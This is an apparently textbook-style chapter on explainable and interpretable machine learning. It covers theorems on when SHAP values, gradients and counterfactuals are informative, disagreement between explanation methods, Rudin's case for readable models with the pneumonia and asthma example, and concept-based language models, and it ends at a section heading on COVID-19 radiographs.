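An explanation can reveal a lot about a model when few functions are possible, as in the two-feature loan model. Suppose the refused applicant knows that the model has two yes/no features, that the four combinations are equally common, and that scores lie between 0 and 1. The bank reports a score of 0.20 and SHAP values of −0.225 for income and −0.175 for debt. The SHAP values add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, so the average is 0.60 and the other three scores sum to 2.2. The difference between the SHAP values implies that high income alone gives a score 0.10 higher than low debt alone. Since no score exceeds 1, low debt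 alone must give at least 0.55, and high income alone at least 0.65. The applicant can conclude that either change alone would lead to approval. But the score for someone with both advantages could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1, so the applicant can't rule out a model that refuses such people.

Real models have many features, and recipients rarely know how complicated the model is. Günther and colleagues proved the following results for tabular data.

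| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function ($\mathcal{D}$), even one with a known limit on its slope ($\mathcal{D}_\alpha$) | a function with known limits on both slope and curvature ($\mathcal{D}_{\alpha,\beta}$) |
| Interventional SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth ($\mathcal{T}_\infty$) | a tree of depth at most $K$ ($\mathcal{T}_K$) |
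| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree in $\mathcal{T}_\infty$ | a tree in $\mathcal{T}_K$ |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a function in $\mathcal{D}$ or a tree in $\mathcal{T}_\infty$ | a tree in $\mathcal{T}_K$ |

An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for trees of any depth, because every input that satisfies the rule gets the same decision. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest is also informative for all the classes in the table's last row, because no nearer input can get a different decision. In practice, counterfactual searches use shortcuts that don't guarantee finding the closest one.

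The proof for gradients shows why an explanation does not narrow down a model's answers on other inputs when the class of possible functions is large. Take any function that gives the applicant the right score, and any finite sample of other inputs. Draw a ball around the applicant's input small enough to contain none of the sample. Near the centre, replace the function with the bank's actual model, and join the two smoothly before the edge of the ball. The new function has the actual model's gradient at the applicant's input but keeps the old answers on the whole sample, so knowing the gradient rules out none of those answers.

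SHAP values draw on more of the input space, but with continuous features they depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A random sample will almost surely contain no such input. A deep enough tree can then give each sampled input its own tiny region with any score, and adjust scores elsewhere to keep the average the same, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ regions, so it can do this for only a limited number of sampled inputs.

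SHAP values exactly recover each feature's contribution in a model that adds up one function per feature. They are still uninformative if those functions can be trees of any depth, because you then can't infer the contribution at one income level from the contribution at another. The results in the table's middle column also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided the anchors don't overlap. Averaging SHAP values over thousands of applicants, a common way to summarise a whole model, is therefore not guaranteed to be informative either.

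This standard is strict because it counts a function as possible however contrived. An engineer who has trained many similar models may reasonably consider most such functions unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the standard to future research. The standard is also lenient in one respect, because it counts an explanation as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood, which may be useless.

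### How far a slope reaches

Suppose another loan model treats income as a continuous number and approves scores above 0.50. An applicant scores 0.40, and a gradient explanation gives a slope of 0.10 per $10,000 of income. Would the model approve the same applicant with $20,000 more income?

Following the slope in a straight line gives 0.60, but the slope may change on the way. If the curvature is at most $\beta$, the slope can drift by at most $\beta t$ after $t$ units. Adding up this drift over the distance $d$ between the inputs $x_0$ and $x$ gives the largest possible error:

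$$\bigl|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)\bigr| \;\leq\; \int_0^d \beta t \, dt \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2} d^2 .$$

If the curvature is at most 0.02, the error is at most 0.04, so the score lies between 0.56 and 0.64 and the model would approve the application. If the curvature can be as high as 0.1, the error can reach 0.20, so the score lies between 0.40 and 0.80 and the model could approve or reject the application. Without a limit on the curvature, we can't conclude anything about the score.

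The applicant can be sure of approval at some higher income only if the curvature limit is below 0.05. If the limit is higher, no increase in income guarantees approval, because the possible error grows with the square of the increase, while the expected gain grows only in proportion to it. The explanation is 0.10 in every case, so the applicant can't tell from it which case applies.

### Attributions and the effect of changing a feature

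A positive SHAP value doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the score. Suppose a model uses only income, and an applicant scores 0.70 when the average is 0.60. Income's SHAP value is the whole difference, +0.10, but a small increase in this applicant's income could raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

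Bilodeau and colleagues treat the recipient's reasoning as a statistical test. From the attribution alone, the recipient must decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the score rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the model for which the test does worst. The theorem states that

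$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin already reaches the theorem's bound, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof holds the model's behaviour fixed near the applicant and changes it further away to give the attribution any desired value. Two models that respond to income in opposite ways near the applicant can therefore have identical attributions. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which includes moderately sized neural networks but not linear models. It also requires a baseline that includes some inputs outside the region where the behaviour is held fixed.

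To test whether training often produces such awkward functions, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tables, three methods that are more local sometimes did much better: LIME, plain gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On images, every method was close to guessing, although the features were single pixels, which people seldom ask about individually.

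*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions with one number per feature can't represent even some extremely simple functions of a single group of correlated features. Giving a number to the whole group avoids the problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question and answering it by querying the model directly. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. By their formula, $n$ random queries reveal such an effect with probability $1 - (1 - 0.4)^n$, which passes 90% at five queries. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 queries. The guarantee again depends on a known limit to how fast the output can change.

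### Disagreement between methods on one model

Different explanation methods often give conflicting answers for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers from different methods are not comparable. They counted results as disagreeing when the top features differed, the features were in a different order or the signs were opposite. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

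Krishna and colleagues then used rank correlation to compare how six methods ranked the features. A value of 1 means two methods gave the same order, 0 means the orders had no relation, and −1 means one order was the reverse of the other. One of their datasets comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend.

| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
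|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, seven features, neural network | all 15 pairs of the six methods | negative for several defendants in 10 of the pairs |
| News sentences | LIME with the other methods | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News sentences | Kernel SHAP with the other methods | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Photographs, divided into patches | LIME with Kernel SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, single pixels | integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

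Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures the effect of a small change in a feature. The second also accounts for the size of the feature's value or its distance from a baseline, so a feature with a large effect per unit can still score low if that value or distance is small.

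In practice, few users resolve disagreements this way. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations in an online study, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do in 86% of responses. Krishna and colleagues call for better measures of which explanation to trust. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct, because the answer depends on which mathematical conditions the user wants. On either view, an explanation can still be wrong because a method approximates its own target badly. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. This removes the practical annoyance of conflicting explanations, but agreement produced by training is weak evidence that either explanation is faithful.

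### Disagreement between equally accurate models

Even with a single explanation method, the reasons can depend on which of several good models the bank happened to train. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model, logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets. The models' average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. The study compared their SHAP rankings in 93,510 pairs, using only inputs that all five models classified the same way, about 68% of the total.

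The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs, and 76.8% differed in at least one of the top three features. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in a tree-based model (38% of the weight) and age in the logistic regression (42%). In an income dataset, sex was regularly among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for the tree-based model, so a fairness audit could reach different conclusions about two models that make the same decisions.

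Two models that agree on a yes/no classification can have different SHAP explanations that are both faithful, because SHAP values describe the scores behind the classification, and those scores may vary in different ways. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average, whatever the other features are, but a tree-based model can give income more importance when debt is high. Thackshanaramana argues that if the real relationship contains such interactions, the gap between the two kinds of model will persist however much data there is.

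The evidence that the type of model causes the disagreement is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values with TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, which can use different value functions. Using LIME for all the models, on five datasets, shrank the gap in average correlation from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear surrogates, which smooth out differences between models, but the use of two SHAP methods could also have contributed to the original gap.

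In a controlled experiment, the explanations of models trained with XGBoost, a tree-based program, had a correlation of 1.000 across different random seeds, but only 0.369 with those of logistic regression. However, XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably just reproduced the same model. Among neural networks of the same kind, 34.4% of pairs had a correlation below 0.5, so they disagreed almost as often as different kinds of model did. The experiment therefore supports the finding that equally good models often have different explanations more strongly than it supports the proposed cause, that the models are of different kinds.

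Thackshanaramana suggests a practical check: explain the same input with several models and average the correlations between their rankings. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time. When it was below 0.5, agreement fell to 34.1%. The cut-offs come from the same datasets as the test, so they may work less well elsewhere, and a bank that has trained only one model can't use the check.

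### Explanations without guarantees, and with them

These limits matter much less to someone who can run the model than to someone who can't, such as an applicant who receives a letter from the bank. An engineer who sees a suspicious feature near the top of an attribution can change the feature and see what happens to the output. The explanation only has to suggest where to look, and a wrong suggestion wastes some time. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

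For recipients like the applicant, Günther and colleagues propose issuing an explanation together with information about its stability. A gradient explanation would then include a distance $r$ and a limit $\delta$ on how much the gradient can change per unit within that distance:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \leq \delta \, \|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x_0 .$$

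They proved that this makes gradients informative even for the class $\mathcal{D}_\alpha$, for which a gradient alone is uninformative. In the income example, the bank could report the slope of 0.10 with $r$ just above 2 and $\delta = 0.02$. The applicant could then work out the range from 0.56 to 0.64 without knowing anything about the rest of the model.

Someone still has to show that the limit holds. Testing the model on a finite number of inputs can't do this for an arbitrary function, because the slope could change sharply between the tested points. The bank would need to know something about the model's structure, or restrict the model during training. The applicant would also need a reason to believe the bank, since a provider can make explanations look harmless.

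In both cases the guarantee depends on the model being simple in some known way. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple, and their theorems prove one version of this for tabular data. The conjecture lends some support to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly.

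## Building interpretable models from the start

Rudin proposes training only models that a person can read, instead of training the most accurate model available and explaining it afterwards. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from what the model computes.

In the loan example, the bank could allow only scores that add one contribution for income to one for debt. The best such score starts at 0.60, then adds or subtracts 0.20 for income and 0.15 for debt. The original model's scores are in brackets.

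| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.55 (0.60) |
| **High income** | 0.65 (0.70) | 0.95 (0.90) |

The additive score is off by 0.05 in every case because it can't represent the interaction between income and debt, but it leads to the same four decisions as the original. An applicant who knows the three numbers can work out every other applicant's score, which the SHAP values alone didn't allow. But whether the two models agree depends on the cut-off. If the bank approved only scores above 0.58, the additive model would refuse applicants with low income and low debt, while the original would approve them.

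A readable form doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the model. The model can have too many terms to follow, and readers can mistake its correlations for causes.

### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Older programs built such models by adding one condition at a time, and could end up with 200 conditions where five would have done. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, instead describes a search for the best balance between errors and length:

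$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \right).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of readable models, and $\lambda$ is the training accuracy the builder would give up to make the model one rule shorter. Of the bank's 400 past borrowers, 160 defaulted, so approving everyone misclassifies 40%. The single rule "if income is low and debt is high, refuse; otherwise approve" misclassifies 100, or 25%. The search therefore keeps the rule if $\lambda$ is below 0.15. A second rule could not reduce the errors, because the list already predicts the more common outcome for each kind of borrower.

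CORELS, a program that finds the provably best rule list, produced a list of three rules from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

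A scoring system adds up points, as doctors often do to estimate a patient's risk. RiskSLIM, another program, chooses the points by solving

$$\min_{b_j \in \{-10, \dots, 10\}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Bigl(1 + \exp\bigl(-y_i \textstyle\sum_j b_j x_{i,j}\bigr)\Bigr) + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}[b_j \neq 0],$$

where $b_j$ is the number of points for feature $j$, $x_{i,j}$ is that feature's value for person $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the outcome. The first part penalises poor predictions and the second penalises each feature used. One resulting score for arrest within three years of release has five terms, each worth one point. At least two prior arrests add a point, for example, and release at age 40 or over subtracts one. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

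### Additive models

Fixed points can't show that a feature matters more at some values than at others. A generalised additive model replaces them with a curve for each feature, and a later version adds terms for selected pairs of features:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

The function $g$ converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. For probabilities, this scale is usually the log odds. A reader can inspect each $f_j$ as a line graph and each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map. In the loan example, where the contributions add up on the probability scale, one pairwise term of plus or minus 0.05 would restore the original four scores exactly.

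The explainable boosting machine is a modern way to train such a model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it works. The program cycles through the features for many rounds, each time using a single feature to fit a small decision tree to the remaining errors. It also adds the pairwise terms it detects and averages the results from several subsamples of the data. It then combines all the trees for each feature into a single lookup table. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number per term and adds them up.

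### The asthma case

The best-known example of what a readable model can expose began with a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project and revisited its data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

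A less accurate program that learned readable rules produced one saying that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The researchers showed the rule to the doctors on the project, who thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The doctors considered asthma so serious a risk that hospitals admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care, and the care was effective enough to bring their death rate below average. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive.

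The team knew several ways to correct how the neural network handled asthma, such as removing the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had picked up. For instance, it might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant patients if they had also received unusually aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, but with a weight they could see and change by hand.

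Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It had 46 curves and 10 pairwise terms, and its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern reappeared. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original team had not noticed these patterns, which may have the same cause. A doctor could delete such a term or redraw its curve. Because each term averages zero over the training data, deleting one leaves the average risk score unchanged.

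Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the unedited model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide what care patients receive.

Some patterns were visible but still ambiguous. The predicted risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that the second might reflect doctors treating the oldest patients differently or might be an artefact. They warn against reading any of the curves as causal. Retraining the model with a correlated feature added or removed can also change a curve.

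Their second model predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many to examine one by one, so they sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's risk and showed the top six. This list is much like a feature attribution, except that the numbers are the model's exact terms. Someone who sees only the top six could easily miss a fault like the asthma term if it were further down the list.

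### Concepts and prototypes as readable parts

Additive models need inputs that mean something to a person, which single pixels don't. A concept bottleneck model first converts the input to concepts and then predicts from the concepts alone:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y.$$

The first step, $\phi$, is usually a neural network trained on examples labelled with the concepts. The second, $\psi$, can be a simple weighted sum. A bank could use such a model on scanned documents. The network would estimate whether the applicant has a high income and low debt, and the weighted sum would combine these estimates into a score. A loan officer who spots a wrong estimate could correct it and see the new score.

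The bottleneck discards any useful information that the chosen concepts don't cover. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe hybrid designs that carry this information through a side channel, which improves accuracy but leaves part of the prediction unexplained. A concept can also carry information that its label omits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The final sum is still exact, but the label misdescribes what the concept contributes to it. If the bank's network inferred "high income" from the employer's letterhead, the additive score would not reveal this.

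Rudin's example for images is the prototype network, which learns typical parts of the training images for each class, such as the head or throat of a bird species. It classifies a new photograph using a weighted sum of the photograph's similarities to these parts. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

However, the prototypes are often less varied than they should be. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, explain that ordinary training pushes the internal representations of all images in a class towards a single point. Several prototypes can then end up matching the same part of the bird, so the model presents one piece of evidence as several. The paper's method forces the prototypes of each class to be at right angles to one another. It also penalises overlap, because prototypes at right angles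 can still respond to the same place.

### Rudin's argument and the accuracy trade-off

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of opaque models shouldn't support high-stakes decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users can't tell in advance which cases those are. This is a strong argument against surrogates, but it doesn't apply to every method, since a counterfactual can be true of one altered input without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin's better objection to such explanations is that they can leave out too much for people to make sense of the model.

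A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Some of her reasons for preferring interpretable models are practical. If clerks make an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A judge may not know about this omission, but could see it at once in a readable score.

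Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, particularly when the data is structured and has meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different learning methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

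Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the number of equally good models. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \epsilon\},$$

where $L$ measures error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Limited data often can't distinguish between many different models, so this set can be large, and a large set probably includes some simple ones. Suppose the original loan scores are exactly right about repayment. Their expected squared error is 0.175, because individual outcomes are still uncertain, and the additive score's is 0.1775. A tolerance of 0.0025 is enough to admit the additive score.

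This makes an accurate readable model likely in many domains, but doesn't prove that one exists for a given task or that a search will find it. Predictive multiplicity also remains, since the readable model is only one of several the bank could have picked.

The table compares the AUCs of additive models with pairwise terms to those of three common alternatives. The first two rows come from Caruana and colleagues, and the others come from Liyanage and Thayasivam.

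| Prediction task | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| Return to hospital | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.783 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The additive models match or nearly match the best opaque model on every task. The last three rows are benchmarks from the documentation of the software that implements explainable boosting machines, so its developers had an interest in the result. When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the heart disease test, the additive model scored 0.887, slightly below the benchmark figure for logistic regression. The table also omits neural networks, which beat logistic regression by 0.09 on one of the original pneumonia datasets.

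### Replies to Rudin

All five tasks in the table use structured data, where Rudin's case is strongest. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* objects that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, and that in many institutions the black box "is now the environment". It proposes keeping the language model to extract facts from documents and passing them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities that experts specify in advance. A person refused a benefit could then challenge a particular link in the diagram. But the paper treats translating text into variables as an unsolved problem, and an error there would resemble a wrong concept in a bottleneck model.

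Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, gives a theoretical reason why a fully readable language model would be less capable. Language models are thought to represent concepts as directions in their internal values, and can hold far more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions nearly at right angles. If every direction had to have one clear meaning, the number of concepts could grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions instead of exponentially. Yang also considers a single concept layer insufficient, because it can't show which step of a long computation went wrong. As a compromise, Yang proposes several readable checkpoints inside the model, but existing systems of this kind mostly handle narrow tasks.

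Many organisations use models that they bought or inherited and can't retrain. Rudin sees policy as the only solution, because companies profit from keeping their models secret. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. Outsiders may have only black-box access to a secret model, and post-hoc methods are among the few tools they can use. An organisation with its own records of outcomes could still train a readable alternative.

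Readable models can also take more work to build. Finding the best rule list or scoring system is computationally hard, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adjusting a medical score by hand before turning to RiskSLIM. Additive models are easier to build. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained one on the income data in about four minutes, although Caruana and colleagues needed two to three days on ten computers for the hospital readmission model. Rudin argues that in high-stakes settings the extra work costs little compared with a flawed model.

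### Language models trained to be interpretable

By 2026 researchers had also applied such constraints to language models. The largest example in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (word fragments).

The constraint applies near the end of the network. Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module rewrites its internal state as a sum. The last layer is linear, so the score $s_y$ of each candidate token $y$ splits exactly into three parts:

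$$s_y = w_y \cdot k + w_y \cdot u + w_y \cdot r .$$

$k$ combines known concepts from a library of more than 33,000, $u$ combines unlabelled concepts that the model forms during training, $r$ is the remainder, and $w_y$ holds the last layer's weights for the token. Guide Labs got the known concepts by having a language model tag millions of documents and then grouping the tags. It then trained a second program to label the whole training corpus. Extra training penalties push the model to detect the labelled concepts and to keep the unlabelled ones distinct from them.

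Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison doesn't isolate how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models also differ in other ways. Guide Labs made a more direct comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module, and found that the module had a small, fixed effect on how performance scales with compute. That trend is also uncertain, because the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

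The known and unlabelled concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to the token scores, but a person can read less than that because the unlabelled concepts have no descriptions. A language model rated how well the tokens promoted by each known concept matched the concept's name, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. Guide Labs doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable, and the network that computes the concepts remains opaque.

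Guide Labs accepts that post-hoc methods can succeed, but says that standard training doesn't guarantee it. A classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal values shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, but these may not be the ones the model computes with. Removing a word from the input may create a kind of input that was absent from training. A model's written reasoning may not match its computation.

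Steerling-8B avoids part of this problem because it learned to fill in hidden tokens, so its training data already included a marker for missing information. Guide Labs uses this marker as the baseline for integrated gradients. The method still has to run the model on blends of the marker and the real token, which don't occur in training.

Another approach makes the connections throughout the network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a language model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they removed everything the model didn't need and found small circuits whose parts often matched natural concepts. Making the weights sparser reduced the model's ability, but using a larger model improved the trade-off between ability and readability.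 *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

This more thorough readability exists only at a much smaller scale. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found it hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, reports that this limit still holds and that the method needs substantially more compute than ordinary training.

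### When each approach makes sense

An organisation that controls training should try a readable model first when a decision is based on a table of meaningful features. Rudin proposes that the law could forbid an opaque model where an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least require companies to report how well readable methods perform. Even without a law, it is useful to test readable methods, because the organisation can then measure the difference in accuracy instead of relying on a general belief about the trade-off. If the bank found a gap in AUC of 0.002, it would have little reason to score applicants with a model that nobody can read. A gap of 0.09, as in one of the pneumonia datasets, would be a real loss that the bank would have to weigh against the risk of hidden faults.

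Post-hoc explanation is a sensible choice when nobody can retrain the model, or when the task needs abilities that interpretable models don't yet have. It also suits an engineer who can test what each explanation suggests by running the model, and it can help with an additive model that has thousands of terms.

A concept bottleneck suits tasks where people can name the relevant concepts in advance and check whether the model detects them correctly. These checks matter because a neural network produces the concepts, and people can read only the step from concepts to prediction. To find out why the network judged an applicant's income to be high, a bank would still need a post-hoc method.

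## Checking whether a model relies on the right evidence

In a well-known demonstration that explanations can expose a flawed model, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

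Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the husky-wolf classifier's predictions. It mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky, and got the other eight right. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the patches behind each prediction, and answered the questions again.

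| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, both mistakes pointed to it, and nearly half the students had already thought of it. Every student also looked at the photographs twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time even without the explanations. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) recommends randomly assigning some participants to do the same task without explanations, which would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of a second look.

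### From a suspicion to a confirmed fault

Accuracy on held-out data often misses such faults. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that this data often contains the same spurious correlations as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of pages from other websites, because it had learned to rely on message headers and authors' names. A version trained on cleaned posts scored 88.6% on held-out posts and 69.0% on the other pages, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the model that did worse on other websites.

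Explanations offer another way to look for the fault. Suppose the bank's model checker examines a new loan model with dozens of inputs.

1. The checker states what the model should rely on: income, debts and payment history. It is best to do this first, because almost any pattern can seem reasonable afterwards.
2. The checker computes explanations for a sample of applications, including some that the model is known to have got wrong.
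3. Comparing the explanations with the list, the checker finds the version number of the application form among the top features.
4. The checker forms a hypothesis. The bank introduced a new form in a year when few borrowers defaulted, so the model may have learned to favour the new form.
5. The checker tests the hypothesis by switching the form version on 1,000 applications, leaving everything else alone and counting how many decisions change.

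For an image model, the first step names a part of the picture, such as the lungs, and the last step edits the picture.

Only the fifth step, running the model on altered applications, confirms the finding, because an attribution alone doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed. If 180 of the 1,000 decisions change, the model depends on the form version, even if the explanation method is flawed.

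The test needs a control because an edit can change a model's decisions for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The checker could make a similar edit to another irrelevant field and see whether it changes fewer decisions. The explanation method can have a control too. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes tests in which a feature becomes correlated with the label only after training. The model can't have learned to use that correlation, so an explanation that now highlights the feature is a false alarm.

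Retraining is a slightly different test. It shows whether the model would do better without the signal. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people with no expertise in machine learning to read explanations of the religion classifier and mark words to delete. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, each taking under four minutes per person, the classifiers did much better on the other websites, which none of these people had seen.

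However, a model can improve after retraining for other reasons. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method in which a "teacher" decides which altered images to add to the training data. One control uses a teacher that decides at random, to check that any gain comes from the teacher's judgement and not just from the extra images. Deleting a feature can also fail to remove the signal. If the bank dropped the form version, the model could still infer it from the application date.

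### A shortcut in COVID-19 radiographs

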